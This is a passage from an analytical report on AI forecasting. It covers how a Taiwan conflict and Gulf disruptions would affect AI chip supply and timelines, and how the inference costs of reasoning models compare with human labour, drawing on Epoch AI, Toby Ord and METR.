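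The Gulf was more exposed. Iran struck ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon and Oracle and threatened Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site being built for OpenAI. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than a tenth of the world's AI data centres. If a tenth of a year's new chips had been meant for the Gulf and had not been used anywhere else, the world's stock of compute would have ended the year 6% below trend, a delay of less than a month.

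Epoch AI thought the most important direct effect of war might be on investment, because Gulf oil money funds AI companies. That funding amounted to tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry was about to spend $1 trillion a year. Losing $50 billion a year would cut spending by a twentieth and, after a year, leave the stock of chips about two weeks behind where it would otherwise have been.

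### What happened after April

The disruption lasted long enough to test the forecast fairly. Iran lifted its blockade in June after agreeing to extend a ceasefire, but its Revolutionary Guards declared the Strait of Hormuz shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). American strikes resumed on 8 July, according to Soha's *Xuất khẩu LNG của Qatar đạt mức cao nhất* (2026). In August ship trackers saw no Qatari LNG pass through the strait, though MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) notes that some tankers may have sailed with their transponders off.

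LNG shipments picked up in September. In October Qatar's main terminal loaded 2.7 million tons of LNG, down from 6.2 million in February, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. Kpler's *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026) forecast in early October that the Strait of Hormuz would not fully reopen within six months.

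TSMC grew throughout, with third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier and above its own forecast, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%, mainly, the company said, because of the cost of starting up a new manufacturing process. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reports that it was TSMC's sixth record quarter in a row.

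Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because it also rises when prices do. But the computing power of the chips sold also kept growing at its usual pace through mid-2026, so Epoch AI's view of chip production held up. The war doesn't explain the jump in chip rents between February and April either. A 70% rise in the price of electricity would add about eight cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, while the rent for a Blackwell chip rose by $1.33.

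Chipmakers could solve the problem with money because gas and helium were still for sale, but money would not make up for a war that closed their own factories.

### What depends on Taiwan

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a typical AI chip is made. Nvidia designs it, TSMC usually makes the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS, and firms such as Hon Hai assemble the servers. TSMC does its manufacturing and packaging almost entirely in Taiwan.

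TSMC's factory in Arizona started making chips for Nvidia in early 2025. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, pointed out that these chips would still have to be sent to Taiwan until they could be packaged in Arizona. They thought the United States was unlikely to be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment to as much as $250 billion, including packaging plants, according to Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs*.

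The other options, Samsung and Intel, have both begun making chips of the same generation as TSMC's newest, though Samsung is still trying to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, according to Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore*. Neither has much room for new customers. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates that demand for the most advanced production is 110–120% of the industry's capacity.

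Nvidia also couldn't simply send its designs to another company's factory. Each company's process is different, so engineers would have to rework the chip and then spend time raising the yield. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that the whole move would take years. So a sudden loss of Taiwan in late 2026 would probably leave the world with a small fraction of its usual supply of AI chips. Factories in Arizona could make some processors but might have nowhere to package them.

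### Blockade, invasion and destroyed factories

A blockade would stop chips from leaving Taiwan and supplies from entering. In a report that Insurance Journal (2026) carried in February, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62%. Manufacturers would use up their stocks within weeks. Taiwan also imports its gas by sea, so the chip factories could lose power even if they were undamaged. Recovery could start as soon as the blockade ended, although Bloomberg thinks idle factories might need months to resume exports. It models a yearlong blockade but expects a real one to end much sooner.

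China might also use a blockade to take over TSMC without a war. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which military exercises cut TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company. If TSMC accepted, chip production could recover quickly, but American laboratories could still be short of chips.

An invasion would probably stop production even if every factory survived. Taiwan's government or TSMC's own staff might sabotage the equipment. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up its factories, because the threat wouldn't deter Beijing and the loss would damage morale at home. They find quiet sabotage more credible. Engineers could, without orders, contaminate the optics of the machines that print chips or spoil the photomasks that carry the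 patterns. Flying out key people from a workforce of about 73,000 would work only if Taiwan held out long enough.

*DeepSeek and Taiwan* argues that Taiwan's chip factories would stop working as soon as war began, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would withdraw technical support and engineers would flee. If that is right, whether China captured or destroyed the factories would make little difference to chip supply in the first year. It would matter later, because undamaged factories could restart if the engineers and suppliers came back.

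Bloomberg's war scenario includes shipping disruption and export bans as well as the loss of Taiwan. Production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%, compared with 60% in a blockade. These figures cover all advanced electronics, and AI chips depend on Taiwan more than most other advanced electronics do. The table applies the earlier stock formula to several sizes of loss, each lasting a year.

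| Share of usual deliveries that still arrive | Stock after a year, as a share of trend | Months behind trend |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (Bloomberg's blockade) | 64% | 6 |
| 25% (Bloomberg's war) | 55% | 8 |
| 10% (nearly all AI chips lost) | 46% | 10 |
| None | 40% | 12 |

### Twenty months or fifteen years

Estimates of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's chip factories differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how a conflict would affect AI forecasts, cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC and another that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

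The longer figure comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 newsletter that introduced a podcast. It argues that replacing Taiwan's industry would take trillions of dollars and that the factories, tools and skills would all be slow to rebuild, but it gives no calculation. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a guest on the podcast, was slightly less pessimistic. He thought new factories would take a few years at best, and that without Taiwanese engineers to run them the industry would be at least a decade behind.

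The essay links to a report for the 20-month figure but doesn't explain how the report reached it. The essay describes this figure as the time rivals would need to match TSMC's technology. That is a much smaller task than replacing its output, because a company could make chips as good as TSMC's and still lack the factories to make enough of them. ChinaTalk's figure covers the whole industry, including Taiwan's suppliers of materials, and assumes the engineers are gone as well. It also predates the Arizona factory and the newest processes at Intel and Samsung.

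The estimate that a war over Taiwan would cut chip production to the level of the early 2000s looks too pessimistic. In 2024, about 38% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips was outside Taiwan, as was about 69% of the capacity for less advanced ones. Production could fall that far only if a lack of Taiwanese materials also stopped most of the factories elsewhere.

Twenty months looks too short for AI chip production to recover. A new advanced factory takes three to five years and more than $20 billion to build, according to bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. An expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* warned that one well-placed missile could stop new iPhones for three years. Three to five years is therefore a reasonable central guess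 for regaining pre-war output. AI companies might regain their supply sooner if they outbid phone makers for the advanced production that survived.

### Chips already installed

Once a chip is in a data centre, it no longer depends on TSMC. A distant war would not interrupt the electricity, cooling and occasional repairs that chips in the United States need. Breckenfeld described the result for cloud companies as "you only have the chips you already have".

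New chips would keep coming online for three to six months after the factories closed, because of the installation lag. The stock of chips would then level off and slowly shrink as chips failed. On trend, the stock would have grown 4.6-fold in 20 months. After 20 months without deliveries, it would be at 22% of the trend level, or 18% if a tenth of the chips failed each year.

A laboratory could still repeat its largest training run, with better methods each time, but it couldn't do a run ten times larger without giving up most of its other work. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, a 20-month halt would push the one-month horizon from September 2027 to about May 2029. The real date would be somewhat earlier, because algorithms would keep improving for a while.

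### A simulation of an invasion

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, simulates how an invasion would affect two AI laboratories and includes its code. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The laboratories, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In May 2025 OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute, but its compute grows 3.4-fold a year while DeepCent's grows fivefold.

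In May 2026 China gives DeepCent the chips of its domestic rivals, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. An invasion then destroys Taiwan's chip industry, in one version in November 2026. New chips reach OpenBrain at an eighteenth of the previous rate, but the US government gives it its rivals' chips too, which also multiplies its compute by 2.5. Each laboratory's progress is the sum over months of

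$$C_t^{\,\alpha}$$

where $C_t$ is its compute in month $t$. The post runs one version with $\alpha = 1$, so that progress follows compute, and another with $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so that it follows the square root. With the square root, four times the compute gives only twice the progress. The post bases this on the estimate in *AI 2027* that compute and algorithms have each contributed about half of past progress.

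The post concludes that the United States keeps its lead if progress follows the square root of compute and China doesn't steal a leading American model. If progress follows compute directly, DeepCent catches up in October 2028, 41 months after May 2025.

Assuming that progress grows with the square root of compute helps OpenBrain, because it gives more weight to the early months, when OpenBrain was far ahead. If progress is instead proportional to compute, most of the total comes from the latest months, when DeepCent has more chips. Under either assumption, DeepCent passes OpenBrain in monthly compute in December 2027, 13 months after the invasion.

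The post's conclusions make the two versions look further apart than they are, because the post runs them to different targets. With the same settings and no theft, the model gives these dates for when DeepCent's total progress catches up.

| Progress follows | US pools its chips | US does not pool |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | October 2028 | February 2028 |
| Square root of compute | February 2029 | May 2028 |

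Changing the rule moves the date by three or four months, while pooling moves it by eight or nine. The assumption about Chinese compute growth matters even more. In the post's forecast, an invasion leaves both countries with only domestic chips, yet DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If that growth fell to 2.5-fold at the invasion and the United States pooled its chips, DeepCent would never catch up under either rule.

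Another weakness is that the model doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so a laboratory keeps advancing at its old pace after its chip supply stops. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing the two sides than for estimating how long a war would delay AI. The invasion dates it used, March and November 2026, have both passed without a war.

### State money and pooled chips

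A government at war might spend heavily on AI and take control of chips that companies now use separately. Traders on Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money prediction market, gave an 18% chance that this boost would outweigh the loss of chips. One commenter thought such a war would be too short for military research to make up for the damage to chip supply.

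Money would help less than it does in peacetime. A government can't buy chips that nobody is making, and its bids would mostly raise the price of existing chips. It could pay for new factories, but they would take years to build. It might also have to replace private investment. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the world economy about $10.6 trillion in the first year, and warns that the shock could crash US markets, which are heavily invested in AI.

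Pooling compute could help quickly. A laboratory that received 2.5 times its present compute would gain about a normal year of growth. If it had been splitting its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, it could also double its research compute by no longer serving customers. Together, the two steps would multiply research compute by five, equal to about 21 months of growth, which in theory would make up for a 20-month halt.

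The laboratory could take over the country's other chips only once, and every other laboratory would lose both its chips and the revenue that covers its costs. The pooled chips would sit in separate data centres with different software, so they would be less useful for a single large run than the same number in one place. A forecast for the best model might therefore change little for a year or two, but a forecast for all laboratories would move later.

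War could also bring direct attacks on AI projects. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes possible strikes on factories and data centres, and secret government projects with little room for safety research. In its account, AI could be delayed for a long time everywhere if both sides sabotaged each other thoroughly enough. Pooling resources into one leading project would make sabotage easier, since the enemy would have a single target.

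### Which side would lose more

Bloomberg estimates that in its war scenario, China's manufacturers would lose about 30% of their chip supply, compared with 65–75% for manufacturers in the rest of the world, including the United States. China would lose less because its own factories would keep running and its government would keep their chips at home. Its GDP would still fall further in the first year, by 11% compared with 6.6% in the United States.

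*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that an invasion of Taiwan would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage. A strategy game about AI has produced similar results. In about a third of the recent games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), China moved against Taiwan mainly because of compute, which led to the seizure of TSMC's factories. American companies fell back significantly, and in some games China restarted production for its own use. The results depend on what players and organisers believe about chips, so they are better evidence of how a crisis might start than of who would win it.

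China also depends on Taiwan. Its leading developers have relied on Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented abroad, and the United States would certainly cut these off in a war. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026), American export controls have already constrained Chinese AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* therefore suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage. The United States would still have the Arizona factory and Intel. If attacks disabled the chip factories in both countries, its larger stock of installed chips would matter even more.

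In the first year or two, the United States would probably stay ahead, because its laboratories would start with far more chips and could pool them. A longer shortage would favour whichever country expanded its own production faster. China now has the bigger domestic industry for older chips, but it can't buy the best machines for making advanced ones. Restarting captured factories would be difficult, because the machines need constant care from engineers and foreign suppliers who might refuse to help.

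Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a shrinking window for China, because each factory and packaging plant that TSMC opens in America reduces what the United States would lose in a war. A war in 2027 would therefore set American AI back more than the same war in 2032. They fear that this gives Beijing a reason to act early if it comes to believe it is falling behind permanently, although they expect politics to matter more than chips in any decision to invade.

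## When a reasoning model costs too much to use

A model can come out on time and still cost too much for most people to use, which METR's trend doesn't account for. People also mean different things by "too costly", so a model can be too costly in one sense and a bargain in another.

### Three meanings of "too costly"

A model may cost more than a human would for the same task. Comparing the price of one attempt with a wage isn't enough, because attempts fail. Suppose a firm tries the model first and hires a person only if it fails. Let $C$ be the cost of the attempt, $K$ the cost of checking the result, $p$ the chance of success and $H$ the cost of the person. On average the firm spends $C + K + (1-p)H$, which is less than $H$ only when

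$$C + K < pH$$

At a model's 50% horizon, $p$ is one half, so trying the model first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than half as much as the person. If a software engineer costs $120 an hour, a 27-hour task costs $3,240, so the attempt and the check must cost less than $1,620. The check can be expensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

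Some researchers divide $C$ by $p$ instead, which gives the average cost of a success if the firm can keep retrying. This estimate is too optimistic for AI agents. According to METR, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so paying for more attempts at those would have been a waste.

A model may also cost more than the result is worth. If the finished task is worth $V$, the attempt loses money when $C + K$ is greater than $pV$, even if a human would have charged more. For example, METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR re-ran their final programs, the gains turned out to be measurement noise, so the runs cost more than their results were worth.

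Finally, a model may need so much computing power that its owner can't offer it widely, even to customers who would pay. Moonshot reached this limit in July 2026, when it stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3. It could instead have raised the price until demand fell to what its chips could serve. A company in this position can either turn customers away or charge more than some of them will pay.

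### The early o3 results

In December 2024, it cost more to use an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles than to pay people to solve them. The puzzles were easy for most people but very hard for language models of the time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of o3 at two levels of compute. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% of a private set of 100, at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts at each, it solved 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

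The extra attempts were even worse value than the average. They cost about $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 each.

These dollar figures are estimates because the tested model had no public price. ARC Prize used the prices of other OpenAI models and has revised its figures twice. The latest version uses $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro. The token counts are more certain, and the higher setting used about 170 times as many tokens as the lower one.

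The higher setting would also have been hard to offer widely because it took about 57 million tokens per puzzle. If a million users had each asked one such question, they would have used as many tokens as all of OpenAI's business traffic did in about six and a half days of October 2025. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the public model was not the one ARC Prize had tested. The company may have changed the model for reasons other than cost, so this is only weak evidence that the tested version was too demanding to sell.

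Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimated how long such a cost would last. It put the cost of the higher setting at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed about threefold a year, and the price of compute was falling about 1.4-fold a year, so total costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take five years to close.

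### Hourly cost, the sweet spot and the saturation point

In December 2025, Ord applied the same question to METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both triple each year, the cost of AI relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best models become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

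To test this, Ord calculated each model's hourly cost on a task at its 50% horizon, using the hours a human would need. A model that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it lets each agent run until more spending stops helping, and sometimes spends many times more than necessary. Ord therefore used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, rather than METR's total spending. The chart plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent, with both on logarithmic scales.

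On such a chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of one. The human curve roughly follows one of these lines, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. A model's curve starts off steep and then flattens. If $h(c)$ is the horizon a model reaches with spending $c$, its hourly cost is $c/h(c)$, and Ord marks two points on the curve:

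- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to this point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. Beyond it, the gain is less than 10%.
- The saturation point is where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that a tenth is an arbitrary choice, but it roughly marks where each curve levels off, which is close to what METR's published horizons measure.

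The table gives some of Ord's figures.

| Worker | Lower hourly cost | Hourly cost near the longest tasks it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (its full horizon of 1.5 hours) |

The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 for o3, all well below the human rate. But models were much more expensive near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and about $240 for a two-hour task, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much.

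Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, some of METR's trend comes from spending more per task, and real uses of AI will fall further and further behind it.

### Doubts about Ord's figures

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR's page suggested that the prices for OpenAI's newer models were still estimates based on the cost of the older o1. Ord therefore thought the true costs might be several times lower, and warned against relying on the comparison with human wages. This matters most for o3. If its true cost was a third of the estimate, running it at its full horizon would cost about $117 an hour instead of $350, slightly less than a person.

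The chart also covered only a few models. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, so the claim that costs are rising exponentially rests on a weak correlation across models. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows the same relationship for more models, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

Another problem is that the chart's cost axis shows the most an agent may spend on each task, which can be far more than it usually spends. For example, an agent might need a $200 limit to finish a few four-hour tasks. Those successes raise its estimated horizon to two hours, although it spends only $10 on each two-hour task it completes. Ord's method gives a cost of $100 an hour for this agent, but it actually spends $5 an hour on those two-hour tasks. Estimates from agents' token counts and public prices put the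 cost of successful runs near a model's horizon at around 3% of the human cost, and this share does not rise from one model to the next. Those estimates may be too low, because agents tend to succeed at the tasks that happen to be cheap.

Evidence on tokens is mixed too. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked at the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. It reports that the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, which would keep the cost per human hour about the same for long and short tasks. But its examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. On those figures, tokens per human hour would rise about 17-fold from a minute to an hour and 25-fold from an hour to a week.

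AISI also found that the best models' 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks rose from about two hours to 14 when it raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, so each hour of horizon took almost three times as many tokens. This supports Ord's point that a model's longest tasks are its worst value for money. Newer models gain more from a higher limit, and AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. METR could therefore report faster progress just by raising its own limit.

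### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds mainly to a companion essay in which Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer chains of reasoning. Users pay for the longer chains every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often take more steps and that the cost can be large at first. But it doubts that the cost lasts, because Ord's analysis of METR's chart includes only models that were the best available when they came out and leaves out the cheaper models that can do the same work a year or two later.

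Epoch AI gives several reasons why a given capability gets cheaper over time. Developers can use distillation to make small models that match large ones. Engineers reduce the compute needed to produce each token. Models also learn to reason more briefly, as Claude Sonnet 4 did compared with Sonnet 3.7. New chips do more arithmetic per dollar, although a jump in chip rents like that of early 2026 can cancel this gain for a while.

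The main example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall, but calls this estimate very rough.

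If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. If they fall fivefold a year, it would cost $2,000. At these rates, the thousandfold gap for the early o3 would close in three to just over four years, instead of the five that Ord expected.

Epoch AI also lists reasons why the fall in cost might slow. A model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Distilled models are often brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so benchmark costs may fall faster than the cost of ordinary work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that newer models improved across seven benchmarks mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They did not consistently use fewer tokens, so much of any fall in cost has to come from cheaper tokens.

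### How both claims can be true

Ord compared the costs of different models working at the limit of their abilities, while Epoch AI compared the cost of reaching one fixed score at two dates. The cost at the limit can rise while the cost of a fixed score falls, just as the newest phone can get more expensive while last year's model gets cheaper. METR's note on ways to measure AI agents cites a 2026 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that describes both trends, with any given level of ability becoming much cheaper while the highest level takes more and more money to reach.

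To see how the two trends combine, suppose a company will pay up to $60 an hour, half the human rate. Three models come out a year apart, and each costs twice as much per hour at its full horizon as the one before. Ord did not estimate a rate of increase, so the doubling is only an illustration. The table shows how long the company must wait to afford each model's abilities.

| Hourly cost at release | Wait if costs fall fivefold a year | Wait if costs fall tenfold a year |
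|---|---|---|
| $120 | 5 months | 4 months |
| $240 | 10 months | 7 months |
| $480 | 16 months | 11 months |

Each of these abilities becomes affordable fairly soon, as Epoch AI expects, but the wait gets longer with every model, as Ord fears. The horizon the company can afford still grows exponentially, only more slowly than the best horizon. If the hourly cost at release grows by a factor of $a$ each year and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of $d$, the affordable horizon's doubling time is longer than METR's by a factor of

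$$1 + \frac{\ln a}{\ln d}$$

With $a = 2$ and $d = 5$ this is 1.43, so if the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the affordable one doubles about every five. If hourly costs at release don't rise, $a$ is one and the two doubling times are equal. The company then always waits the same number of months, and a forecaster can add that delay to the date from METR's trend.

The disagreement is therefore about whether hourly costs at release are rising, which neither side has measured well. Ord's correlation suggests they are, but estimates from token counts suggest they aren't.

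### The expenditure horizon

METR proposed another way to compare agents with people in July 2026. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it does at least as well as a person would with the same money. Above that budget, the person is the better buy. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the results an agent and a human achieve by spending $x$, METR defines it as

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

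The measure suits problems where progress comes in small steps, such as making a program faster. Agents tend to win at small budgets because they find the easy improvements quickly, but then they stop finding new ones. METR compares this to picking the apples within reach, after which a second run of the same agent finds few left.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun. Two of the top contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken an average of 24 hours each and together had cut training time by 9.8%. That is about 15 hours of work per 1%. METR based its figure of $2,500 per 1% on estimates like this one, at $150 an hour.

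Of the six models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had the lowest expenditure horizon, at $0, and Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. With $3,300, Opus 4.8 and a person would each be expected to speed up training by about 1.3%. Opus 4.8 generally does better than the person with less money and worse with more.

These results depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be $120 if a person needed $1,000 for each 1%, and $14,400 if a person needed $10,000. A tenfold change in the assumption changes the result 120-fold, so the dollar figures are much less reliable than the finding that newer models do better than older ones.

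METR also charged the agents for the chips they used in experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but counted only labour for the people. This probably matters little, because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. METR thinks a better setup would have cut the agents' costs without dramatically changing their horizons. Some of the agents' changes were also brittle tricks that worked only for this contest, so its maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

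A laboratory can use both an agent and a person, although the expenditure horizon assumes it must choose one. The cheapest approach is to run the agent until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, then switch. METR calls the money saved this way the cost saving, and in its illustration the saving is much smaller than the expenditure horizon.

If agents ever beat people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR would then compare the cost of reaching the same result with agents and with people.

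### Costs in late 2026

Some agents are now far cheaper than people on long tasks. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test in which Epoch AI had Opus 4.7 build a software package that would take an engineer two to 17 weeks. The model worked alone for 14 hours and used $251 in tokens. At 40 hours a week, that is between $0.37 and $3.14 for each hour of human work, about as cheap as the best sweet spots in Ord's chart, on a task dozens of times longer. But this is the price of one success, and a fair hourly cost would include failures. Opus 4.7 might fail at most other tasks of that length.

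People who use agents heavily can still run up large bills. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices, as much as two junior AI researchers working eight-hour days at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Nobody has published how many hours of human work those agents replaced, so it isn't known whether they were cheaper than people.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which gives some idea of what the agents were worth. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's compute. If an agent budget is worth 40% of a researcher, it is worth $480 a day at METR's wage, a fifth of its $2,400 list price. At the same 40%, it would be worth the list price only if a researcher cost $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million a year.

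The $2,400 figure overstates what the agents cost OpenAI, because the company pays for the chips but not for a profit margin. An outside firm that paid list prices and ordinary salaries could easily find using the same agents too expensive.

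## Why a delay need not change the order of costs

Chip prices change while a delayed model waits for release, so the model's running cost depends on its release date as well as its design. The fourth premise in the claim about shortages and war is therefore wrong as worded. The claim's conclusion, that a delay does not change the order of costs, can still be right, because the models are ranked by their costs on the same day.

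### Compute times price

The cost of running a model on a task is the compute the task needs, $q$, times the price of compute at that date, $P$:

$$c = q \times P$$

A model's design largely determines $q$, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token and a longer chain of reasoning has more tokens. $P$ is the same for every model that runs on the same chips.

Suppose a small model needs five chip-hours for a coding task and a large one needs twenty. An hour on a Blackwell chip cost $2.75 in February 2026, so the task would have cost $13.75 with the small model and $55 with the large one. At April's price of $4.08, it would have cost $20.40 and $81.60. The large model costs four times as much on both dates because it uses four times as many chip-hours at the same hourly price. A customer who will pay at most $60 could use both models in February but only the small one in April.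 The price rise makes the more expensive model unaffordable first, but it does not change the order of costs.

"Order" can also mean which model in a series is the first to cost more than a person when it comes out, here called the crossing model. Finding it means comparing models at the price on each one's release date, so the price no longer cancels and a delay can change which model is the crossing model.

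Even on a single day, the ranking of costs applies only to a fixed result. METR (2026) describes agents and people by curves of score against spending, and points out that one is cheaper by the same ratio at every score only if the two curves differ by a constant factor in spending. They may not, because newer models seem to gain most at high spending. Suppose an older model gets better results than a newer one for less than $10 and worse results above that. A customer with $15 would do better with the newer model. If the price of compute doubles, any given result costs twice as much from either model, so the order of costs for that result stays the same. But the curves now cross at $20, so the customer would do better with the older model.

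### The first model that costs more than a person

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and each needs four times as much compute as the last to do an hour of human work. The first costs a tenth as much as a person. If the price of compute falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 between releases, so each model costs about 2.3 times as much as the one before. The first four then cost 10%, 23%, 53% and 123% of what a person would. The fourth is the crossing model because it is the first to cost more than a person.

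If releases slow to one a year and prices keep falling at the same rate, each model costs only 1.33 times as much as the last. The ninth costs about as much as a person, and the tenth costs more. If prices stop falling, each model costs four times as much as the last, and the third costs 160% of what a person does.

In general, if each model needs $m$ times the compute of the last, prices fall by a factor of $d$ a year and releases are $\Delta$ years apart, model number $n$ costs

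$$c_1 \left(\frac{m}{d^{\Delta}}\right)^{n-1}$$

where $c_1$ is the first model's cost as a share of a person's. When $d^{\Delta}$ is at least as large as $m$, costs never rise and no model crosses. With the numbers above, that happens if releases are more than about 15 months apart.

The table shows the crossing model and how long after the first release it arrives.

| Price of compute | A release every six months | A release every year |
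|---|---|---|
| Falls threefold a year | Fourth, after 18 months | Tenth, after nine years |
| Falls 1.4-fold a year | Third, after one year | Fourth, after three years |
| Stays the same | Third, after one year | Third, after two years |
| Rises to 2.6 times after the first release, then stays | Second, after six months | Second, after one year |

A threefold fall in price a year is fast. Better chips alone give about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year, so the rest would have to come from software that runs the same model with less compute. The rise in the bottom row is as large as the 2026 rise in H200 rents.

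The effect of a delay depends on its cause. If a developer holds its models back for longer safety tests, chips keep getting cheaper while it waits, and more of the series stays affordable. A shortage delays the models but also keeps chip prices up, so the crossing model is the second or third however slowly the releases come. The November export rule falls between these cases. It delays Chinese developers without raising prices elsewhere, so an open-weight model that comes out late could be cheaper on arrival if American companies host it.

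The same reasoning applies to the three models that cost $20, $60 and $200 and the customer who will pay $100. If the shortage delays the third model by six months while prices fall threefold a year, it would cost about $115 at release. An eight-month delay would lower that to $96, and the customer could use all three.

The fourfold growth in compute is an illustrative assumption. Ord suspects that the hourly cost of the best models is rising, but the estimates from token counts show no rise. If those estimates are right, there may be no crossing model.

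### Efficiency gains that reach some models

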